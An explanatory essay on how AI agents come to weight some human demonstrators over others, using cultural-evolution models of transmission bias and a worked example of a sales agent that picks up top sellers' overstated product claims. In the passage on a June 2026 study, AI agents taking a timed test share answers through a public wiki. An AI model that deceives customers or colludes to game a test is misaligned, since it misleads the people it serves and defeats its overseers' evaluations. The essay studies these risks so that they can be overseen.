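# Which Humans AI Agents Learn to Imitate, and How to Oversee the Choice

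## What it means for an AI agent to learn from some people more than others

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing software with little step-by-step direction. Most of them get much of their behaviour from records of people doing similar work. For example, a software company might train an agent to sell its product over the phone, using recordings of calls by its 100 salespeople. Most of the salespeople describe the product accurately, but some overstate what it does by promising features that do not exist or savings that no customer has seen. Whether the agent overstates too, and how often, depends on whose calls shape it most.

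Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how training turns recordings into behaviour. The question of whom learners copy when they have many people to choose from is older in cultural evolution, the study of how skills, habits and beliefs spread and change as people learn them from one another.

### From recordings to behaviour

A *demonstrator* is a person, or another agent, whose behaviour or text a learner can copy. *Imitation learning* means training an agent to reproduce recorded behaviour instead of giving it a reward to maximise. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, in which the agent learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. On a sales call, the action is the salesperson's next remark, and the agent assigns a probability to each possible remark based on the conversation so far. For each remark in the recorded calls, the training program adjusts the agent's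 parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make what the salesperson actually said slightly more probable. If a customer asked whether the product works offline and the salesperson wrongly said yes, training makes "yes" more likely, because no step in the procedure checks the answer against the product.

Most current agents have a language model at their core, and a language model starts out much like a behaviour cloner for text. It learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next word in a sequence from the words before it (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, *Generative AI at Work*, 2023). Everyone who wrote part of that body is, in a small way, a demonstrator. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). This includes software code and synthetic, or computer-generated,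 text, so some of the demonstrators are machines.

Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples picked for the job, in this case the sales calls. After that, they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several replies to the same question, human evaluators rank them, and developers use the rankings to train a scoring function. They then use that function to train the model towards replies that score well. This goes beyond imitation, since the evaluators influence the model through the replies they approve and need not show it how to do anything.

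A demonstrator's *weight* is their share of the influence on what the learner does. Weights are rarely equal, even when nobody intends them to differ. Plain behaviour cloning treats every recorded remark alike, so a salesperson with more recorded remarks has more weight. Weight can also vary with the situation. If only two of the hundred salespeople ever sold to hospitals, they will largely determine how the agent talks to hospitals.

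### Transmission biases

The theory of unequal copying took its present shape in the 1980s. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a mathematical treatment of cultural transmission in 1981. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) then used methods from population biology to build a general theory of culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. Unlike genes, which come only from parents, a habit can come from a teacher, a friend or a stranger, so the learner has some choice about whom to copy.

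The natural baseline for analysing selective learning is a learner who copies a demonstrator at random. If six in ten demonstrators have a habit, this learner has a 60% chance of picking it up, so on average the habit stays equally common. A *transmission bias* is any regular departure from random copying. "Bias" is used here in its statistical sense and doesn't imply a fault. Random copying is often a poor policy. *Social Neuro AI* (Bolotta and Dumas, 2022) summarises research on many species in which learners do better by being selective about what, when and from whom they learn.

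Boyd and Richerson divide the biases into direct, frequency-dependent and indirect ones. Egozi and Ram (2023), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, illustrate these with a table tennis beginner choosing how to hold the paddle.

The beginner might try out the grips that other players use and keep the one that works best. Boyd and Richerson call this direct bias. It is now more commonly called *content bias*, which means copying a behaviour because of the behaviour itself, whoever shows it.

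A beginner might also choose a grip by how many players use it. Suppose 60 per cent of the players use the same grip. If 80 per cent of beginners adopt it, they show *conformist bias*, which means adopting the majority behaviour more often than its share among demonstrators. If only 40 per cent adopt it, they are biased against the majority. If 60 per cent adopt it, most beginners are doing what the majority does, but they show no conformist bias, because random copying would give the same figure.

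Finally, the beginner might watch a match and copy the grip of whoever scored more points. The grip itself goes unexamined, and the score stands in for it. Boyd and Richerson call this indirect bias. Others call it demonstrator-based bias, since the learner chooses a person and takes the behaviour along with the person. (A textbook chapter by Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla, *Biased transmission*, gives "model bias" as another name. The "model" there is the person whom others copy, which invites confusion in writing about AI.)

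Demonstrator-based bias takes several forms, depending on which feature of a person leads the learner to copy them. *Success bias* is copying those who are seen to get better results, as when a new hire on the sales floor copies the opening line of the colleague at the top of the monthly sales table. *Prestige bias* is copying those whom others respect or attend to, whatever their results, such as the colleague whom everyone else quotes and goes to for advice. *Similarity bias* is copying those who seem to share the learner's group, goals or values, such as a colleague who sells to the same kind of customer or has the same idea of what a good salesperson owes a customer. *Model 4*, a tutorial by Mesoudi, points out that age can also serve as a cue, because old demonstrators have had time to gather useful knowledge.

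Success and prestige are the hardest pair to distinguish, partly because authors use the words differently. Some writers whom Egozi and Ram discuss use "prestige" to mean success in another field, as when villagers copy a great fisherman's way of growing yams. Egozi and Ram instead distinguish how well a person seems to do from how many others have already copied that person. In their model, copying by apparent success acts like natural selection and favours the better trait, while copying by the number of earlier copiers acts like random drift and speeds up agreement largely regardless of which trait people agree on.

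Success and prestige are hard to separate in real workplaces. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a simulation study of how scientists adopt theories, leaves reputation out of its model because prestige, status and affiliation are too entangled with success among real scientists to isolate the effect of success. The top seller in a company is probably also admired, and may get the best leads as a result. Someone who sees the agent imitate the top seller can't tell from that alone which bias led it to do so.

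### Where some people come to count for more

A human apprentice both chooses whom to copy and does the copying. For an AI agent, choosing and copying are separate processes, and different parties influence the choice at different times.

The company makes the earliest choice when it decides which calls go into the training set. Training Industry's *Driving Revenue With AI-Powered Sales Training*, a trade press article, recommends fine-tuning on the conversations of a company's top-performing sellers. This is success bias, applied by managers before the agent has processed any calls. Data selection can also favour people by accident, for example when only one office records its calls or when the longest-serving staff have left the most recordings. Anyone whose calls are left out, for whatever reason, has zero weight in the fine-tuning.

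Training can then change how much weight each remaining person gets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a model which sees many examples of a task, such as sales pitches, some done well and some badly, can implicitly learn what sets high performers apart. If each call is labelled by whether it ended in a sale, and the company later asks the agent for calls that end in one, the agent will lean towards the people who close deals. Ratings can also change the weights. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) compare the machine to a student who offers a range of solutions and the human evaluators to teachers who pick the best. An evaluator who likes a confident tone gives more weight to every salesperson who talks that way, without ever having heard of them. Evaluators who don't know the product well may reward an overstatement because it sounds like a clear answer.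 Brinkmann and colleagues warn more generally that when unrepresentative experts design and evaluate a system, it can reproduce and intensify their biases.

Finally, once an agent is deployed, its parameters normally no longer change, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads, such as a customer's emails, a colleague's notes, a web page or messages from other agents. Brinkmann and colleagues mention language models that picked up a tendency to repeat users' stated views. In a more recent case, from June 2026, thousands of AI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass each other answers. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote. The probability that an agent chose a particular page, username or wording was close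 to that option's share of what the agent could see, and the page it was viewing had the most influence.

That is nearly the random baseline and involves no prestige. Yet it gives great influence to whoever happens to write first, or to write while the others are quiet. It also adds demonstrators the developer never chose, which on the sales floor could include a customer, a competitor or another company's agent.

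A check at one of these points does not cover the others. The company could balance its recordings across all 100 salespeople and then undo the balance with a few hundred ratings. Even if it got both the recordings and the ratings right, the agent could still imitate the last exaggerated sales email in the thread.

### Faithful copies of the wrong people

Alignment, in AI research, is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend and within the limits they would set. More data or a better model can often fix an agent that copies people badly, but more accurate copying doesn't fix a poor choice of demonstrators. An agent that imitated the 100 salespeople without error would repeat their overstatements too, and it would get a perfect score on a test of how well it predicts their calls.

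Demonstrators differ in *competence*, how well they do the task, and in *conduct*, how acceptably they do it. Companies measure competence much more thoroughly than conduct. They record every closed deal in a database, but a false promise is recorded only if the customer notices and complains, perhaps months later and to a different department. A manager who uses the available figures to select the best salespeople is therefore selecting for competence, regardless of conduct.

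The agent will also pick up some *hitchhiking traits*, behaviours that spread only because heavily weighted demonstrators happen to have them. A top seller's catchphrase is a harmless example. Overstatement may also be a hitchhiking trait, if the top sellers who overstate would have sold just as much without it. But it may instead help them sell, in which case selecting for sales selects for overstatement directly. The agent may sound the same in both cases, but in the second the company will lose some sales if the agent is honest.

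As Egozi and Ram note, Boyd and Richerson had already suggested that harmful traits can spread widely when indirect bias is strong enough. AI agents can spread them faster. On a human sales floor, a bad habit passes from one colleague to the next, and some will refuse it, but a company can train an agent once and then put copies of it on every call.

Success bias is not necessarily a mistake, because skilled people know things that nobody has written down, and an agent that gave everyone equal weight would lose some of that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the support assistant they studied raised productivity by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among less skilled workers, and they think it may have been passing on the habits of the best ones. The company also does not have to accept the conduct of the people it selects, since it can instruct the agent to be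 truthful or use ratings to penalise false claims. These measures help only to the extent that evaluators can recognise false claims, so part of the problem moves from choosing demonstrators to choosing evaluators.

Very little research addresses this problem directly. The closest recent work is probably *Alignment by Socialization*, in which Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite Boyd and Richerson and model an agent that learns from experience how to trade off its task against a rule of conduct. They conclude that a badly designed environment can socialise an agent as effectively as a good one. But their agent learns from what its environment rewards, and they do not ask which people in that environment it copies.

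Other studies address related questions. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) covers artificial agents that imitate behaviour, and ends with the hope of more exchange between AI and cultural evolutionary psychology. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) takes its framing from cultural evolution, but its simulated learners have an expert to observe, which settles in advance whom they should copy. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) mainly covers AI as an instrument for measuring culture and as a new force within it.

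Predicting what the sales agent will do therefore means combining results from researchers who mostly were not writing for each other. Research on cultural evolution identifies cues that might lead an imitator to copy someone, and describes mathematically what happens when they do. Only experiments on AI models can settle whether a given training procedure responds to any of those cues.

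## Writing the prediction as a model of weighted copying

Suppose a learner has n demonstrators, and the question is whether it will pick up one habit of theirs, such as overstating what a product does. Let xᵢ be 1 if demonstrator i has the habit and 0 if not. Let wᵢ be that demonstrator's weight, with the weights scaled so that they add up to 1. The learner's predicted chance of showing the habit, p′, is

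p′ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If three salespeople have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third overstate, then p′ = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Boyd and Richerson used this kind of weighted average for habits that vary by degree, such as how fast someone talks, where a learner can blend several people. Egozi and Ram also treat the weights as probabilities, so that each learner copies one person outright and picks person i with probability wᵢ. Then p′ is the share of learners who end up with the habit. An AI agent draws each reply at random from the probabilities it has learned, so p′ is easiest to read as how often the agent overstates when the occasion arises. The xᵢ can also be fractions, so a salesperson who overstates on three of ten relevant calls has xᵢ = 0.3.

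*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect imitation learning to work roughly like this. It analyses an idealised learner with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, where each training example is equally likely to come from any of several experts. The learner ends up with the plain average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't be higher than the best expert's. The proof assumes that all the experts face the same situations. Real training data can break that assumption, for example when it comes from a sales floor where only two people ever call hospitals.

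With equal weights, every wᵢ is 1/n, so the sum is p, the share of demonstrators with the habit. This gives p′ = p, which is the random-copying baseline.

The AI agents that edited a public wiki in June 2026 came close to this baseline, but De Marzo and colleagues needed one correction to describe how they worded their messages. An agent that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. So the equation has a floor for each of the two competing forms:

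p′ = a + (1 − a − c) p

Here a is the chance of writing a form that nobody on the page has used, and c is the chance of writing the rival form when nobody on the page has used the rival. The sum a + c averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. In the weighted sum, the model's existing habits act as one more demonstrator with weight a + c. For the sales agent, this extra demonstrator is everything it learned before it saw the company's calls. If that material taught it to write like an advertisement, it may overstate somewhat even when none of the 100 salespeople do.

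### Bias towards a behaviour and bias towards a majority

Content bias makes a demonstrator's weight depend on the behaviour itself. *Model 3*, from the same series of tutorials by Mesoudi as *Model 4*, derives the standard equation by following people who already have one habit or another. Suppose a share p of them use a catchy opening line, and they keep it. Each of the others, a share 1 − p, meets one person at random. With probability p that person uses the line, and the listener then adopts it with probability B. (Mesoudi writes s for this number.) The new converts are a share B p(1 − p) of the population, so

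p′ = p + B p(1 − p)

B measures the strength of the bias. At B = 0, the learner is indifferent to the line, so p′ = p. At B = 1, everyone who hears it adopts it. If 20% use the line and B is 0.5, the share rises to 28%. A negative B describes a behaviour that learners avoid.

The equation includes the factor p(1 − p) because a conversion needs both someone who has the line and someone who lacks it. The factor is largest when half the people have the line and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A new agent has no opening line to abandon, but the equation still holds if the new agent compares two demonstrators picked at random. It copies them if they agree, and if they differ it chooses the catchy line with probability (1 + B)/2.

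Conformist bias makes the weight depend on how many others do the same thing. A majority needs at least three people, so *Model 5* follows Boyd and Richerson in giving each learner three demonstrators picked at random:

| How many of the three have the habit | Chance of drawing such a trio | Chance that the learner adopts the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
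| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

Without the D terms, the last column is random copying. D adds a bonus for the majority and takes the same amount from the minority. Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding up the rows gives

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At D = 0 the learner copies at random, and at D = 1 it always follows the majority of its three demonstrators. When D is negative, it leans towards the minority.

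The new factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below ½ and positive when p is above it, so a habit spreads if more than half the people have it and declines if fewer do. If 20% of the salespeople overstate, a learner with D = 1 has only a 10.4% chance of doing so, and the bias protects against the fault. If 60% overstate, the learner's chance is 64.8%, and the bias makes the fault worse.

This equation produces only mild conformity. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that it can't describe a learner whose response is very steep around one half, although experiments have found such responses. In *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020) use a more flexible formula, which raises the number of people who choose each option to a power f and then rescales the results so that the chances add up to 1. At f = 1 the learner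 copies a person at random, and the larger f is, the closer the learner comes to always following the majority.

A language model's *temperature* setting has the same effect. It controls how strongly the model favours its most probable outputs when it generates text. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to f = 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its single most probable output. Zhang and colleagues showed that this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

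Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so picking the most likely move avoids most of them. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

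By the same logic, a low temperature should remove a sales agent's rare faults and reinforce those that most of its demonstrators share. The comparison is loose, though, because a language model picks a word or part of a word at a time. If the salespeople overstate in one stock phrase and are accurate in twenty different ways, the model can favor the stock phrase even if only a minority of them use it.

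### Weights that rise with a cue

Success, prestige and similarity biases need weights that depend on who the demonstrator is. Let zᵢ be demonstrator i's value on some cue, such as deals closed per month. A common choice is to make each weight proportional to exp(b zᵢ), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets:

wᵢ = exp(b zᵢ) / [exp(b z₁) + exp(b z₂) + … + exp(b zₙ)]

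The exponential keeps every weight above zero, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The number b measures the learner's sensitivity to the cue. When b = 0, every exponential equals 1, so everyone has the same weight. When b is negative, the learner favours people with low values of the cue.

Suppose three salespeople close 10, 12 and 14 deals a month. At b = 0, each has a third of the weight. At b = 0.5, they have 9%, 24% and 67%, because two extra deals multiply a person's weight by e. At b = 3, the best has more than 99%, so the learner copies almost only that person. A large b therefore makes a prediction simple but fragile, because it depends almost entirely on how that one person behaves.

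The size of b depends on the units of z. A sensitivity of 0.5 per deal is the same as 5 per ten deals, so readers can't directly compare b between two studies that measure success differently.

Deffner and colleagues used this formula for a farming game in which people chose among four crops. Each player could see what the others in a small group had planted and how many rounds each had spent in the current region. In their version, z was experience, and they estimated b for each player. As in the weighted sum, the chance of choosing a crop is the total weight of the people who planted it.

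A learner may respond to several cues at once, and their effects then add up inside the exponential, each with its own b. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* (Barrett, McElreath and Perry, 2017) applied such a model to 25 wild capuchin monkeys learning to open a hard fruit with stinging hairs. The model allowed for conformity and included five other cues: how quickly the demonstrator opened the fruit, whether it was the top-ranking animal, whether it was related to the learner through the mother, how close the two were in age, and how old the demonstrator was. The monkeys favoured quick techniques and older demonstrators, and showed no conformity. The researchers could compare these explanations because they had recorded which monkeys watched each attempt, over 75 days and 1,441 fruits.

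### Success, and two kinds of prestige

The formula works with any cue, so the hard part is deciding what z stands for. For success bias, z is a result, such as deals closed or customers kept. Learners often can't observe results, or can't tell how much of them is luck, so they may use signs of prestige instead. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) divides these signs into two kinds.

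*First-order cues* are features of the demonstrator. Nakata and colleagues list job titles, academic titles, certain clothes, generosity, displays of pride and a confident manner. These cues are easy to observe but may have little to do with competence. On the sales floor, examples include "senior account director" in an email signature and a voice that never hesitates.

*Second-order cues* are features of how other people treat the demonstrator, such as how much attention they pay to that person or how often they copy them. If colleagues keep replaying a salesperson's calls, that salesperson has second-order prestige, regardless of job title or sales figures.

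The two kinds of prestige cue behave differently in a model, though many researchers measure only one and call it "prestige". A title stays the same however many people copy its holder, so its weight can stay fixed. With second-order cues, being copied makes a person more likely to be copied again.

Nakata and colleagues simulated both, with 100 people and two possible behaviours. In the first-order version, ten people always had ten times the prestige of everyone else. In the second-order version, everyone started equal, and a person's prestige was the number of times others had chosen to copy them. When people often changed behaviour at random, neither behaviour became dominant in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one behaviour dominated until the other abruptly replaced it. They attribute the difference mainly to how unequal prestige became. Once a few people hold nearly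 all the prestige, a change in one person's behaviour can spread to everyone else. The model may exaggerate this effect, since almost everyone in it ended up copying the same person, which they admit is unrealistic.

So measurements of second-order prestige go out of date faster. Someone predicting what an agent will copy can look up job titles once, but has to count replays or citations when the agent learns. Second-order prestige can also affect an agent that cannot detect prestige. If colleagues paste an admired salesperson's wording into their own emails, that wording appears more often in the training data, and plain behaviour cloning gives it more weight.

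The AI agents on the wiki responded only weakly to a cue of this kind. De Marzo and colleagues compared pages that were equally visible in the list of recent edits but had different numbers of authors. A page with a few authors was about 2.3 times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with hardly any, but additional authors, up to fifty, made no further difference. Visibility had a much larger effect. Among pages with similar numbers of authors, one that filled ten lines of the list was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one that filled a single line.

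### The hundred salespeople

Suppose the company from the previous section has 20 top sellers and 80 others. Twelve of the top sellers overstate (60%), and so do eight of the others (10%). That makes 20 people out of 100, so an agent that gave everyone equal weight would overstate 20% of the time.

Suppose instead that each top seller counts five times as much as each other seller. In the cue formula, z is 1 for a top seller and 0 for anyone else, and b is about 1.61, because exp(1.61) is about 5. The company could get the same ratio without meaning to model anything, for example by including five times as many calls from each top seller.

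The 20 top sellers contribute 20 × 5 = 100 units of weight and the others contribute 80, for a total of 180. The people who overstate account for 12 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 68 of those units. So

p′ = 68/180 ≈ 38%

The agent overstates nearly twice as often as its average demonstrator, although the company never asked it to and no salesperson changed their behaviour.

If a top seller counts r times as much as anyone else, the general result is p′ = (12r + 8)/(20r + 80):

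| Weight of a top seller relative to another seller (r) | Top sellers' combined weight | Predicted rate of overstating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (top sellers left out) | 0% | 10% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 56% | 38% |
| 10 | 71% | 46% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 58% |
| Only top sellers included | 100% | 60% |

Going from equal weights to a ratio of five adds 18 percentage points, but going from five to ten adds only 8 more. Success bias can't raise the agent's rate above 60%, the rate among the top sellers, no matter how strong it is. Anything higher would have to come from something else, such as a low temperature or ratings that reward overstatement.

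The prediction passes one half at a ratio of 16. Lowering the temperature makes overstatement less common below that ratio and more common above it. Suppose the agent always chooses between one accurate reply and one overstated reply. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent that has learned to overstate 38% of the time would do so about 27% of the time, while one that has learned from top sellers alone would go from 60% to about 69%.

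The predictions in the table also depend on how much the two groups differ in how often they overstate. Weighting changes the predicted rate by the top sellers' share of the weight minus their share of the headcount, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates. Here that is (0.56 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.10), or about 0.18. If both groups overstated 20% of the time, weighting would not change the prediction. If the top sellers were more honest than the others, favouring them would make the agent more honest than the average salesperson.

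All this covers a single round of learning, from people to one agent. If later agents learn from this agent's calls, the copying compounds.

In the textbook chapter *Biased transmission*, Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla simulate a two-class population with the same structure. They set the weight of a low-status person relative to a high-status one, so that 1 means random copying and 0 means that only high-status people are copied. The sales case corresponds to 0.2. When only about five people in a population of 100 had high status, the behaviour more common among those five usually took over, but in some runs a behaviour that only a quarter of them had took over instead. Chance matters more when few people carry most of the weight, so a prediction from averages should come with a wide margin of error.

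### What to measure

The company needs at least four kinds of information to make this prediction about a real agent.

The prediction first requires data on each demonstrator's conduct, xᵢ, which is usually the missing figure. One more top seller who overstates raises the prediction by 5/180, or 2.8 percentage points, while one more overstating seller among the rest of the staff raises it by about 0.6. If the true number among the top sellers were 8 instead of 12, the prediction would fall from 38% to 27%. An auditor with time to check only some of the staff should therefore estimate the weights roughly, then start with the people who carry the most weight.

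The cues, zᵢ, are easier to find, as long as the company measures the cue that the learner or the person choosing the data responds to. A manager who says the training set contains "the best sellers" may have picked them by sales, reputation or job title. Lists made in these different ways can largely overlap and still include different people who overstate.

The sensitivity, b, is a property of the learner and the training procedure, so it can't be read off the sales records. It has to be estimated from how the agent behaves after learning from people whose cues differ. If every salesperson closed ten deals a month, an agent with a strong success bias would behave exactly like one with none. *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* fitted the same kind of exponential weight to birds solving puzzles for food, and could estimate their sensitivity to rewards only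 when the two solutions gave different rewards.

The company also needs to know what the agent would have done without these demonstrators. It can estimate this by running the same sales conversations through the model from before fine-tuning, with the same instructions and temperature.

### Different biases, same result

Suppose the company trains the agent, tests it and finds that it overstates in 38% of the relevant conversations. This matches the prediction for success bias with a ratio of five, but it doesn't show that success bias was the cause.

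The agent may instead have learned to favor overstatement regardless of who makes it, which would be content bias. This could happen if all 100 salespeople count equally but the people who rate the agent's replies like bold promises. If their ratings give an overstated remark about 2.4 times the weight of an accurate one, the result is again 38%. Equal weights combined with a strong tendency to exaggerate from the model's earlier training could also produce the same figure.

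*Model 4* shows that this kind of overlap can be nearly complete. In Mesoudi's simulation of success bias, a person with the favoured behaviour earns 1 + s and everyone else earns 1. Each learner picks a demonstrator with probability equal to that person's share of all earnings, and copies whatever that person does. The share of people with the behaviour then becomes

p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp)

which rearranges to

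p′ = p + [s/(1 + sp)] p(1 − p)

This is the content-bias equation with B = s/(1 + sp). When s is small, success bias and content bias are almost impossible to tell apart. With s = 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, content bias gives 21.60% after one generation and success bias gives 21.57%. Over 150 generations, both produce nearly the same S-shaped curve. Mesoudi concludes that someone who sees only the curve can't be certain which process produced it.

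The overlap is so close because the behaviour alone determines earnings in that simulation, so copying high earners has the same effect as copying the profitable behaviour. Real salespeople are more useful to an investigator, since eight of the 20 top sellers are accurate and eight of the other 80 overstate. Suppose those eight accurate top sellers, and nobody else, open their calls with a particular harmless greeting. How often the agent uses the greeting can help to identify why it overstates. If it favours top sellers, it should use the greeting about 22% of the time (40/180). If it favours overstatement, it has no reason to favour the greeting and should use it at close to the 8% rate found among the staff.

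Going back to equal weights should bring overstatement down to about 20% if success bias is the cause, but rebalancing the salespeople will reduce it very little if the ratings are the cause.

Conformity is just as easy to misdiagnose. Researchers have often inferred it from an S-shaped relation between how common a behaviour is and how likely others are to copy it. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) simulated ten situations, and two produced that shape without any conformist bias. In one, everyone copied at random from the same five people out of 100. Small groups tend to be more uniform than the population they come from, so behaviours common in the population were even more common among the five. In the other, people preferred one of the two behaviours.

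Both situations have counterparts in AI. An agent that seems to follow the majority may be following a few sources that dominate its data, or it may have preferred the popular option from the start. Acerbi and colleagues recommend testing for existing preferences in a group that has seen no demonstrators, and recording who copies whom. A developer can test for existing preferences by testing the model before fine-tuning. Recording who copies whom requires keeping each demonstrator's identity attached to the training examples. A company that removes names from its recordings to protect privacy may lose this information unless it replaces them with consistent codes.

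More data of the same kind won't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *Bridging theory and data* (Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *equifinality* for cases in which several processes are compatible with the same pattern. It recommends simulating the candidate processes before collecting data, then checking whether the planned analysis can identify which process produced each simulated dataset. For the sales agent, this would mean simulating one set of test results from success bias and another from content bias. If the planned test can't distinguish these two sets, it won't distinguish the two biases in a real agent.

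In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) found in simulations that change over time reveals more about the underlying process than a snapshot does. They suggest that researchers try to rule out processes that probably did not produce the data, because identifying the single one that did is often too ambitious. Here, the 38% figure alone rules out conformist bias as the only explanation for the rise in the agent's rate. Only 20% of the salespeople overstate, so conformist bias would have pushed the rate down.

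## What experiments show about whom people copy

Applying the model to a real case requires estimates of a learner's sensitivity to a cue, b, and the strength of conformity, f. Psychologists and anthropologists have estimated both for people. In most of their experiments, students make choices on a computer, can see what others chose, and earn money for good choices.

### Results first, then the majority

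McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, had 163 students at the University of California, Davis, run imaginary farms. Each student belonged to an anonymous group of four to seven and planted either wheat or potatoes each season. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, with random variation, and nobody knew in advance which was better. Students ran four farms in turn, each for 15 seasons, and the better crop could change from one farm to the next. From the second season on each farm, students could open boxes on the screen to see what each group member had just planted and how much it had yielded.

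The researchers expressed five possible learning strategies as formulas and tested how well each predicted 7,900 choices. In the strategy that predicted far better than the rest, a student compares the two crops' average yields across the group and favours the better crop if the gap is clear. If the yields are about equal, the student leans towards the more common crop. With the fitted values, the majority has about 62% of the social influence when the gap is half a unit and about 8% when it is one unit.

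The estimate of f was 1.95. If four out of five neighbours planted wheat and yields were tied, the social part of the formula would favour wheat 94% of the time, compared with 80% for random copying. But social information had a weight of only 0.34, and the student's own experience had the remaining 0.66. A student whose experience favoured neither crop would therefore plant wheat about 65% of the time.

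These students compared crops rather than farmers. The equivalent on a sales floor is asking whether overstatement pays, whereas success bias, as usually described, means copying whoever tops the sales table. The two are nearly the same in a game where a season consists of one choice, but real salespeople differ in hundreds of ways. McElreath and colleagues point out that signs of success outside the laboratory usually reflect many behaviours at once. A neighbour's good health, for example, could come from diet, religion or close family ties. People may then copy all sorts of things from successful people, which is how hitchhiking traits start. The game also reported yields without error, so people probably relied on results more than they could at work.

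Students in other laboratories also combine several cues. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments with 255 people, nearly all students at St Andrews. The six tasks included finding the richer of two patches of apples, recognising rotated shapes and comparing the pitch of tones. In the apple task, participants made a choice, rated their confidence and then saw what 4 to 12 other people had chosen. They were more likely to switch to an opposing majority when it was more lopsided, when they saw more people's choices and when they were unsure of themselves. Unsure participants had good reason to copy, because they were wrong more often. In the fourth experiment, participants rarely copied someone who performed badly. How readily they copied someone who performed well depended on how well they were doing themselves.

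People who copy at random also respond more strongly to a larger majority, so a stronger response alone does not show conformist bias. In *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) estimated this bias after accounting for what each person would have chosen alone. In their experiment, 174 students in Konstanz chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to factual questions. In each task, students made the first 50 choices privately, which revealed their own preferences, and the last 10 after seeing what five others had picked.

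Conformist copying was the most common strategy in both tasks, especially for the factual questions. In some sessions an outside evaluator looked at six people's choices and picked one person to receive 10 euros, and in others the evaluator picked one person to lose 10 euros. People conformed more when they expected punishment and less when they expected a reward, because someone who chooses what everyone else chose is less likely to be singled out for either.

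No single level of conformity describes everyone. A new salesperson who fears a reprimand may closely copy the habits of others on the sales floor, while a colleague competing for a bonus may look for a pitch that nobody else uses.

### When nobody can see the results

Most learners can't always see who is doing well. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) examines what people do in that situation. In the first experiment, 682 people moved figures around a screen, alone or in groups of up to six, looking for a hidden, slowly moving patch that earned points. They could see one another's movements but not one another's scores. Larger groups scored higher on average. The gain was larger than in simulations where players copied someone at random or moved towards the middle of the group, but it fitted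 a simulation where players reasoned that anyone who stopped moving had probably found the patch.

Learners can also choose whom to copy by looking at how others treat a person. The best-known theory of prestige bias, which Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White published in 2001, starts from this idea. In their account, people who want to learn from a skilled hunter need to spend time nearby, so they defer to the hunter in exchange for access. Newcomers can then copy whoever receives the most deference, without having to judge hunting skill. Since they can't tell which of the hunter's habits matter, they copy many of them.

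*Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020) argues that the experimental support for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In one much-cited experiment, Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) asked adults to design a virtual arrowhead and paid them more the closer their design came to a hidden ideal. Participants could look at five other designs and see how long four other people had supposedly examined each one. A computer had generated these times at random. Participants tended to choose designs with longer viewing times.

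Chellappoo objects that the participants never saw the designers or anyone deferring to them. The participants may have taken a long viewing time to mean that others had chosen the design, which would make this evidence of conformity. More broadly, she objects to experiments that define prestige as being watched, because the theory they test already says that people watch the prestigious. She compares this to testing whether depression is linked to low serotonin after defining depression as low serotonin. Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) used prestige in its everyday sense and attributed quotations to either famous or unknown people. Participants showed no significant preference for the quotations attributed to famous people.

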